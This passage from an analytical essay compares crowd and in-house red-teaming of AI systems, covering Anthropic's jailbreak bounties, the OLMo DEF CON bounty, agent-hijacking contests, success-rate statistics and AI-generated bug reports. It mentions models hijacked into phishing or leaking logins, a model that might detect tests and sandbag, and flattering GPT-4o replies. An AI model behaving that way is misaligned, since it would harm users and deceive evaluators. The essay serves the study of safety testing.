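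No such comparison has appeared, because the organisers never published their report. One participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025). The Decoder, citing *Wired*, reports that people familiar with the matter said the report was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST declined to comment. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 139 findings were serious or whether the developers had already found them.

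### Two rounds against the same defence

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers defence twice, first with a selected group and then with the public. The defence adds two language models to the main one. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the main model's reply during generation and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both to block information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

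The company mainly wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every dangerous question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are the jailbreaks to worry about, because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions and couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

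For the first round, Anthropic invited 405 people to a private bounty with prizes of up to $15,000. Anthropic counted 183 of them as active over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The testers had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to count. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, nobody got more than six.

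The second round was a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels to pass. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, an average of nearly 900 each. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

The public therefore found in a week what the private group had not found in two months. The wider crowd may not be the reason, because the rounds differed in other ways. The first prototype refused far more requests than later versions, including harmless ones, so the public had an easier target if it attacked a less cautious version. The questions, the rules for success and the prizes also differed, with $20,000 on offer for the first universal jailbreak.

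Chance could also explain the result. Suppose testers in both rounds find a universal jailbreak once per 5,000 hours on average. The chance of finding none in the private round's 4,720 hours is e^(−4,720/5,000), or about 39%. If the public round took as many hours, the chance of finding at least one in it is 61%. The chance of both happening is then 24%, even with no difference in the system or the testers. HackerOne doesn't give the hours for the public round, so the actual chance could be higher or lower.

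The private round's failure to find a universal jailbreak was thus less reassuring than it sounded. If *n* tries produce no successes, the success rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. By that rule, the round could only rule out a universal jailbreak turning up more often than about once per 1,600 hours. Ten people working full time could put in that many hours in a month.

Anthropic's automated tests could not have settled the matter either. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. At the lower rate, 44 of 1,000 attacks would succeed. Those 44 successes might come from 44 methods that each get the model to answer one question, or ten of them might come from a single method that gets it to answer ten. The success rate would be 4.4% in both cases, but only the second would involve a universal jailbreak.

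The private testers found an error that the developers had missed. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to the software around the classifiers. After the output classifier flagged a reply as harmful, the system could still send the user up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text). The classifier itself had worked, so testing it alone would not have revealed the error. Sharma and colleagues conclude that testers should attack the surrounding infrastructure as well. Anthropic's staff could have found the error with the same access, so this case is stronger evidence for testing complete systems than for using outside testers.

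### Tests on real traffic

Developers have records of how people use their products that neither volunteers nor institutes can match. To measure wrongful blocking, Sharma and colleagues ran a later version of the classifiers on real requests to Claude and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. Volunteers could find individual examples of wrongful blocking, but they could not estimate the rate, because they don't ask what ordinary users ask.

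A developer can partly answer the context argument in the same way, by replaying real conversations through a new model before release. This tests the model on the Polish complaints and half-finished sentences that the developer's staff would never think to write. But it doesn't show whether a shop's payment tool would have refunded an order twice. Testing in real use can also fail by measuring the wrong thing, as the A/B test of GPT-4o did.

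Real conversations would also help if a model could detect when it was being tested. Suppose a model fails in 1% of real conversations, but detects 80% of staged tests and never fails in those. Testers would then see a failure rate of only 0.2%. OpenAI's 2025 challenge on its open-weight models included a related possibility, sandbagging, among its topics. Distributed testing would not automatically solve this problem. Unlike a real customer's complaint, a volunteer's invented story about a lost parcel might look as staged as a developer's.

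### What central testers found first

Central testing can also find unforeseen failures. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o's voice feature, outside testers it had recruited found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues give this as an example of a new risk that came with a new ability. Few people would have listed it as a harm in advance. Finding it early also helped, since a phone assistant that suddenly speaks in its owner's voice could frighten the owner and be useful to a fraudster.

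Government institutes have also found weaknesses in OpenAI's products. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI credited its work with NIST for insights into two novel vulnerabilities, and that the partnership later grew to include red-teaming of its agents. In contrast to the GPT-4o update, official testers here found flaws that the developer had not. A public contest on the same product might have found them too, but nobody seems to have run one at the same time.

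Institutes are better placed to compare models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* mentions the American institute's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which were easier to hijack than leading American ones. In some cases, the testers tricked them into sending phishing emails, running malware or giving away users' login details. Anyone could have noticed one such failure in an agent built on a DeepSeek model, but establishing that one model is worse than another requires testing both with the same procedure.

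CAISI also plans to improve its own measurements using data it will receive from the contest it describes, including the entrants' attack strategies. In that contest, the more capable models were not always harder to attack, which a developer could not have assumed in advance. If CAISI's own tests later succeed by reusing these attacks, the entrants will have contributed to that success.

Central testers also have the advantage of logs. Anthropic found its models' 2026 break-ins by reviewing old test runs. The victims it had contacted hadn't noticed the break-ins, so they could not have reported them. A customer would likewise be unable to report that a shop's agent had quietly sent their address to a stranger.

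### Which failures each side finds

The cases differ in how close they come to a fair comparison.

| Evidence | Did both sides test the same system? | Was their effort similar? | What is known about flaws only one side found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes | No, the public had far more time | One flaw, which some insiders had sensed |
| Singapore exercises | No central team | No comparison | Nothing |
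| NIST's ARIA pilot | Yes | No, the scripts were very short | Scores only, with no list of flaws |
| CAMLIS exercise | No central team | No comparison | 139 methods in an unpublished report |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Possibly different versions | Unknown | One universal jailbreak, in the public round |
| NIST's work with OpenAI | No open test alongside | No comparison | Two vulnerabilities |

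The evidence is uneven, so any pattern is tentative. Users have been best at finding failures that are obvious in ordinary conversation but that no test measures, such as flattery or an unhelpful television guide. People with local knowledge have recognised insults and stereotypes that outsiders could easily overlook. Large groups with a fixed goal have eventually broken defences that smaller groups could not, though perhaps only because they made more attempts.

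Central testers have done better when a finding depends on access or a controlled comparison. They can test a new ability before anyone has been exposed to it, measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests, and search records for damage that no user noticed. Some of these advantages come from holding the data, so an outside researcher with the same logs might do as well.

Hardly anyone has measured how serious the flaws are. A biased story about prisoners and a universal jailbreak for weapons questions each count as one success in their own exercise, and there is no common scale for comparing them. So even a reliable count of what distributed and central testers each missed would not show which group had prevented more harm.

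The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of testing by application developers. The testers in these cases were users, volunteers, invited experts or government staff, and most of them attacked a chatbot or a mock application. None was a business attacking its own product with its own tools and records. The context argument depends on that kind of testing, and predicts that it would catch failures like the shop's double refund. An AI developer could check this prediction with little effort by asking a few hundred business customers to send in the serious flaws they had found in their own products. It would then count how many it already knew about and how many it could reproduce without the customers' systems.

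## Whether the findings are reliable and get fixed

A developer that collected reports of flaws from its business customers would still have to check each one, and so would the shop. Suppose a customer sends the shop a screenshot in which the agent says a scorched heater is safe to plug in. Before changing anything, the engineers need to know whether the agent will do it again, whether the reply breaks the shop's rules, whether somebody has already reported the problem, and whether it is part of a pattern or one bad output among thousands.

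The engineers would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a reply that the agent gives one time in 20. They also need the whole conversation, because the customer may have said that only the box was scorched, or she may have asked 40 times and sent the one bad answer.

Suppose the advice recurs in 6 of 60 reruns, and the engineers then find an older complaint about a frayed cable. If an instruction to refer all damaged electrical goods to staff would fix both problems, the two reports describe one flaw. The engineers also ask the system about wet kettles and cracked plugs to see how far the pattern extends.

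### The OLMo bounty

Two hundred reports from a public bounty at DEF CON in August 2024 went through checks like these. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to show that it behaved in ways its documentation ruled out, and the organisers had deliberately written claims that no model could meet. Over two days, 495 participants prepared the reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

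*To Err is AI*, an account by the people who ran the bounty, describes how a panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes judged the reports. The panel asked whether each flaw was significant, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation. To save time, it did the quick checks first and fully examined only the reports that passed them. The panel returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant. The most common problem was a single example of a known kind of failure, without evidence that OLMo failed that way systematically.

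The organisers' software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not hide failed attempts. The panel spot-checked the records and found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

Payment caused more trouble. One participant, a security engineer, submitted a series of single prompts that each produced a harmful reply, and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and a $500 bounty for evidence of systematic failure. The small bounty kept people interested, but they could mass-produce jailbreaks to collect it. If, hypothetically, a new variation on a jailbreak took ten minutes and a systematic report took four hours, participants would earn $300 an hour from variations and $125 an hour from reports. The panel saw this problem in practice and stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks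 at the end of the first day.

The engineer was frustrated again, but after several discussions with the panel he gathered broader evidence and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of the money paid. *To Err is AI* argues that he would not have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the later, stricter rule. That is plausible, but the evidence is one person's experience. The paper recommends rewarding single examples, within limits, while building the programme around systematic failures.

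An unintended setting also affected the results. OLMo ran with a separate filter called WildGuard. When WildGuard caught a harmful request, the organisers' software sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. OLMo could fail to follow that instruction, which made jailbreaks easier. The panel discovered this only while processing the reports, many of which directly or indirectly reflected it. Their findings were sound for the system that people attacked, but they would exaggerate the weakness of a system that gave a fixed refusal whenever WildGuard caught a request.

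### Flaws and stated intent

The panel could not have judged the reports without a statement of what OLMo was for. According to its model card, the document that describes a model and its intended uses, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. A policy researcher took this to include legal advice and showed that OLMo readily gave it, sometimes with errors and made-up information. The risk was real, since lawyers had already filed court documents containing cases that other chatbots had made up. But another Allen Institute document, which the participants had not received, already excluded legal advice, so replies that contradicted the model card's claim were outside OLMo's intended use under the other document.

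A written statement of how a model should behave matters when reasonable people disagree about what is harmful. It is hardly needed for clear cases, such as reading out a stranger's address. The OLMo panel had to judge replies whose harm depended on why the user wanted the information. Some requests concerned things that are illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another, such as certain depictions of religious figures. The panel also needed experts, for example to say whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. It suspected that it could handle the reports partly because the hackers had such similar backgrounds, and that a wider public would send reports on many more subjects.

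The same behaviour can qualify for a bounty at one company but not at another. GitHub, which hosts software projects, told researchers in May 2026 that its bounty generally does not cover prompt injection through content that a user chose to give an AI tool. It considers the decision to trust that content the user's responsibility. OpenAI's safety bounty, by contrast, pays for attacks that hijack its agents through text the agents read.

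GitHub's rule tells researchers in advance what to expect, but rules like it also let a company lower its flaw count by promising less. *To Err is AI* suggests that developers combine a list of forbidden uses, which they extend as things go wrong, with a list of uses they have evidence to support. A list of supported uses would make reports easier to judge, but people harmed by a popular use that the developer had never listed would have no listed use on which to base a report.

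### Comparing success rates

The success rates from two exercises may measure different things, even if a panel judges every attempt perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues attribute this to differences in the number of attempts, the goals, the judge and how researchers select their results.

The effect of the number of attempts on the reported success rate is the easiest to calculate. If independent attempts each succeed with probability 0.05, a study that allows one attempt per goal would report 5%, and a study that allows ten would report 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, for the same agent. A reader cannot always convert one figure into the other, because an average does not show how success rates differ between goals. If attempts always succeed for 5% of the goals and never succeed for the rest, the rate is still 5% after ten attempts.

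Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests. The success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% except at the highest randomness settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with randomness. At higher settings, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but fewer requests had almost no chance of succeeding.

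The goals may also be poor examples of harm. One earlier study reported that jailbreaks worked especially well on requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that one clearly asked for something the policy prohibited, seven were borderline and two were harmless. If a model answered all ten, the jailbreak's success rate would be 100%. Success rates for categories such as political activity and crime are also hard to compare, because the researchers may have written much easier requests for one than for the other.

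Changing the judge can even reverse which of two models appears more resistant to attack. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a judge that followed fixed rules counted attacks as successful on 24% of goals for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

A judge's false alarms distort the results more when people can make repeated attempts at the same goal. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its replies as harmful. With one attempt per goal, the reported success rate is 1%. With 50 attempts per goal, it is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, if the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge accurate enough for single attempts may therefore be useless for a contest that allows many attempts.

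Reporting only the most successful of many attacks can overstate its success rate, even when the judge is perfect. Suppose researchers try 20 jailbreak templates on the same 50 goals, and every template has a 10% chance of success on each goal. By luck, the best of the 20 will typically succeed on about nine goals, or 18%. If the researchers report only that template, its reported success rate will be nearly twice its true rate. They can correct this by testing the template on new goals.

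Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define exactly what their success rate measures, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system. They also found that researchers often define success rates ambiguously in published studies and omit the calculation from the code they release, so readers can't make the correction themselves.

### Machine-written reports and duplicates

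Checking reports takes staff time, and language models have made reports much easier to write. In one well-documented case, curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, received a flood of them. Curl is ordinary software, so its bugs are usually easier to reproduce than a chatbot's, but any AI company that invites reports could have the same problem.

While curl still ran a bug bounty, its lead developer, Stenberg, wrote that each report took three or four of the security team's seven members 30 minutes to three hours each. Some reports were made up. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes one that attributed the problem to a function that did not exist and included an invented record of a crash. In January 2026, curl received seven reports in sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but ITPro reported that none described a vulnerability.

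Stenberg had tried several countermeasures, according to the Linux news site LWN. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but did not stop the reports. On 1 February 2026, curl closed the bounty and stopped taking reports through the HackerOne platform.

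When curl went back to HackerOne in March, the invented reports had almost stopped, but reports in general were arriving at about double the 2025 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). According to daily.dev's summary of his post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% or 16%, although nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. AI involvement alone is therefore a poor reason to reject a report. Closing the bounty may have driven away people looking for easy money, but AI tools were also improving over those months, so it is hard to say which change mattered more.

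The number of reports kept rising. By May, curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly newsletter that about ten had arrived each day for several days. If three people each spend half an hour on a report, the lowest of Stenberg's time estimates, ten reports take 15 hours of work. If 15% of reports are vulnerabilities, the team spends ten hours checking reports for each vulnerability it confirms.

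Better reports can take longer to check. Staff can quickly dismiss a complaint about a function that doesn't exist, but when a bug is real they have to work out whether it is a security problem. Stenberg says AI is good at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context. He says assessing each issue takes hours to days, and the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

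Stenberg also gets duplicate reports, because several people run the same tools on the same code. Duplicates reveal no new flaws, but they help the developers set priorities. If five strangers find a flaw with the same tool in one week, an attacker with that tool can probably find it too, so the developers should fix it sooner.

One way to reduce duplicates is to run the tools centrally. In late October, curl joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic. On 5 November, the service sent the team a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg says the email came with material for reproducing each finding and, in many cases, a suggested patch (*curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). He thinks other people would probably have found and reported the same problems separately. One batch in a standard format should take less work to handle than dozens of overlapping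 reports from strangers, although the team still has to assess every claim.

Since 26 October, curl has also asked people to report problems of low or medium severity in public, keeping only more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that over 90% of recent submissions fell below the level that stays private. Outsiders can now help assess these reports and write the advisories. It should also be easier for people to see what others have already reported, though attackers can read the reports too. An AI company could accept public reports of wrongful refusals, but it could hardly do the same for a jailbreak that gets answers to weapons questions.

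### Paying for better reports

GitHub kept its bounty open, but in May 2026 it began to require reporters to check each flaw before submitting it and to include a working demonstration. It welcomed the use of AI tools on the same terms. Low-risk findings that led to a fix would now earn merchandise instead of money. In July, GitHub (2026) announced a permanent invitation-only programme that would pay much more than the public one.

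| Severity of the flaw | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public bug bounty payouts by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers can qualify for the VIP tier's higher rates with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. People without a good enough record on HackerOne can make up to four initial submissions to the public programme.

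The limit should stop anyone from sending hundreds of guesses under one name, but it will also turn away some people who might have found something. If each of a newcomer's reports had a 15% chance of being valid, roughly curl's rate, the chance that all four would be invalid is 0.85^4, or 52%. A careful newcomer should do better than that, because curl's rate includes careless reporters. Still, the limit applies to people with no record, and supporters of distributed testing value newcomers because they notice things that established researchers miss.

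OpenAI instead raised its payments in November 2026. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than quadrupled on average. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones up to $100,000. High-quality reports earn a multiple of the basic reward. OpenAI says a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker could exploit it and develop a fix.

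Higher rewards also make guessing more attractive. Someone who spends $1 on a machine-written report with a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning $30,000 would make $29 on average. The quality bonus does not remove this incentive, because a bad report costs its sender no more than before. OpenAI may cope better with the extra reports than curl's small team. Its engineers already use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, and software that could reproduce the vulnerabilities outsiders report would save much of the checking.

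OpenAI and GitHub both pay more for careful work, but some flaws are harder to demonstrate than others. A researcher can demonstrate a stolen password with one recording. A customer who suspects that the shop's agent treats Polish messages worse can't run the comparison needed to show it. The shop would not have received her report if it accepted only complete demonstrations.

### What gets repaired

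From 2023, when OpenAI launched its main bounty programme, it told researchers to report model safety issues through a separate form because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The safety programme that OpenAI (2026) announced in March accepts some problems that are not security vulnerabilities, but engineers still can't fix a model's tendency to flatter by correcting one line of code.

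Researchers can measure how long developers take to fix flaws in ordinary software. Chromium's developers, for example, took an average of 81 days to fix flaws in versions already in general use. Similar figures for AI flaws are hard to find. The organisers of the large AI contests and bounties have mostly reported attempts, successes and prizes, rather than how many flaws were fixed, how long the fixes took and whether they lasted.

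The OLMo bounty left a better public record than most because the organisers published every change they made to the model card. One change excluded legal advice from the model's intended uses. *To Err is AI* says this substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat the lawyers' mistake, but it does not measure the effect. OLMo could still give legal advice, and the change would not protect a lawyer who never read the card. Similarly, the shop could close its Polish complaint by announcing that the agent supports only English. This would remove the conflict with its stated policy, but it would not help the customer return her kettle.

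Participants also found jailbreaks that OLMo's safety programme had not accounted for. *To Err is AI* says the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard are expected to benefit from the reports, but it doesn't give the number of jailbreaks fixed, repair times or retest results. The bounty therefore shows that outsiders' reports can lead a developer to change its documents within two days, but it is not known whether they made the model safer.

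Developers can sometimes fix an AI system quickly by restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. They rarely have that option with a jailbreak that works on every version they have released. They can add a filter quickly or retrain the model more slowly, and a single "time to repair" would not distinguish between these two fixes.

A flaw can also be fixed at one company but remain at others, because developers rarely share the reports they receive. Most of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined had some process for coordinating with others, but that doesn't show how many reports developers shared with each other or how many repairs followed. Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and the US government's AI Action Plan are beginning to mandate incident reporting. These mandates could improve records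 of real harm, but most red-teamers report flaws before anyone has been hurt.

A retest has to allow for chance. Suppose the agent failed on the heater question in 6 of 60 runs, and after the shop adds its instruction about damaged electrical goods, it answers safely in all 60 reruns. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%. The engineers should also ask the agent about damaged goods they didn't use in designing the fix, since it may have become careful only about heaters. OpenAI tries old jailbreaks on new models, but a researcher can't tell from its general statement that a model has become more robust whether the flaw she reported is gone.

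Even published repair figures could mislead. Suppose the shop confirms 50 flaws in a year and fixes 30 of them in an average of 12 days, but five of those return on a retest. The shop could truthfully advertise an average repair time of 12 days and say that 83% of its repairs held. But 25 of the 50 flaws would still be open, including 20 that were never fixed and so don't count toward the average.
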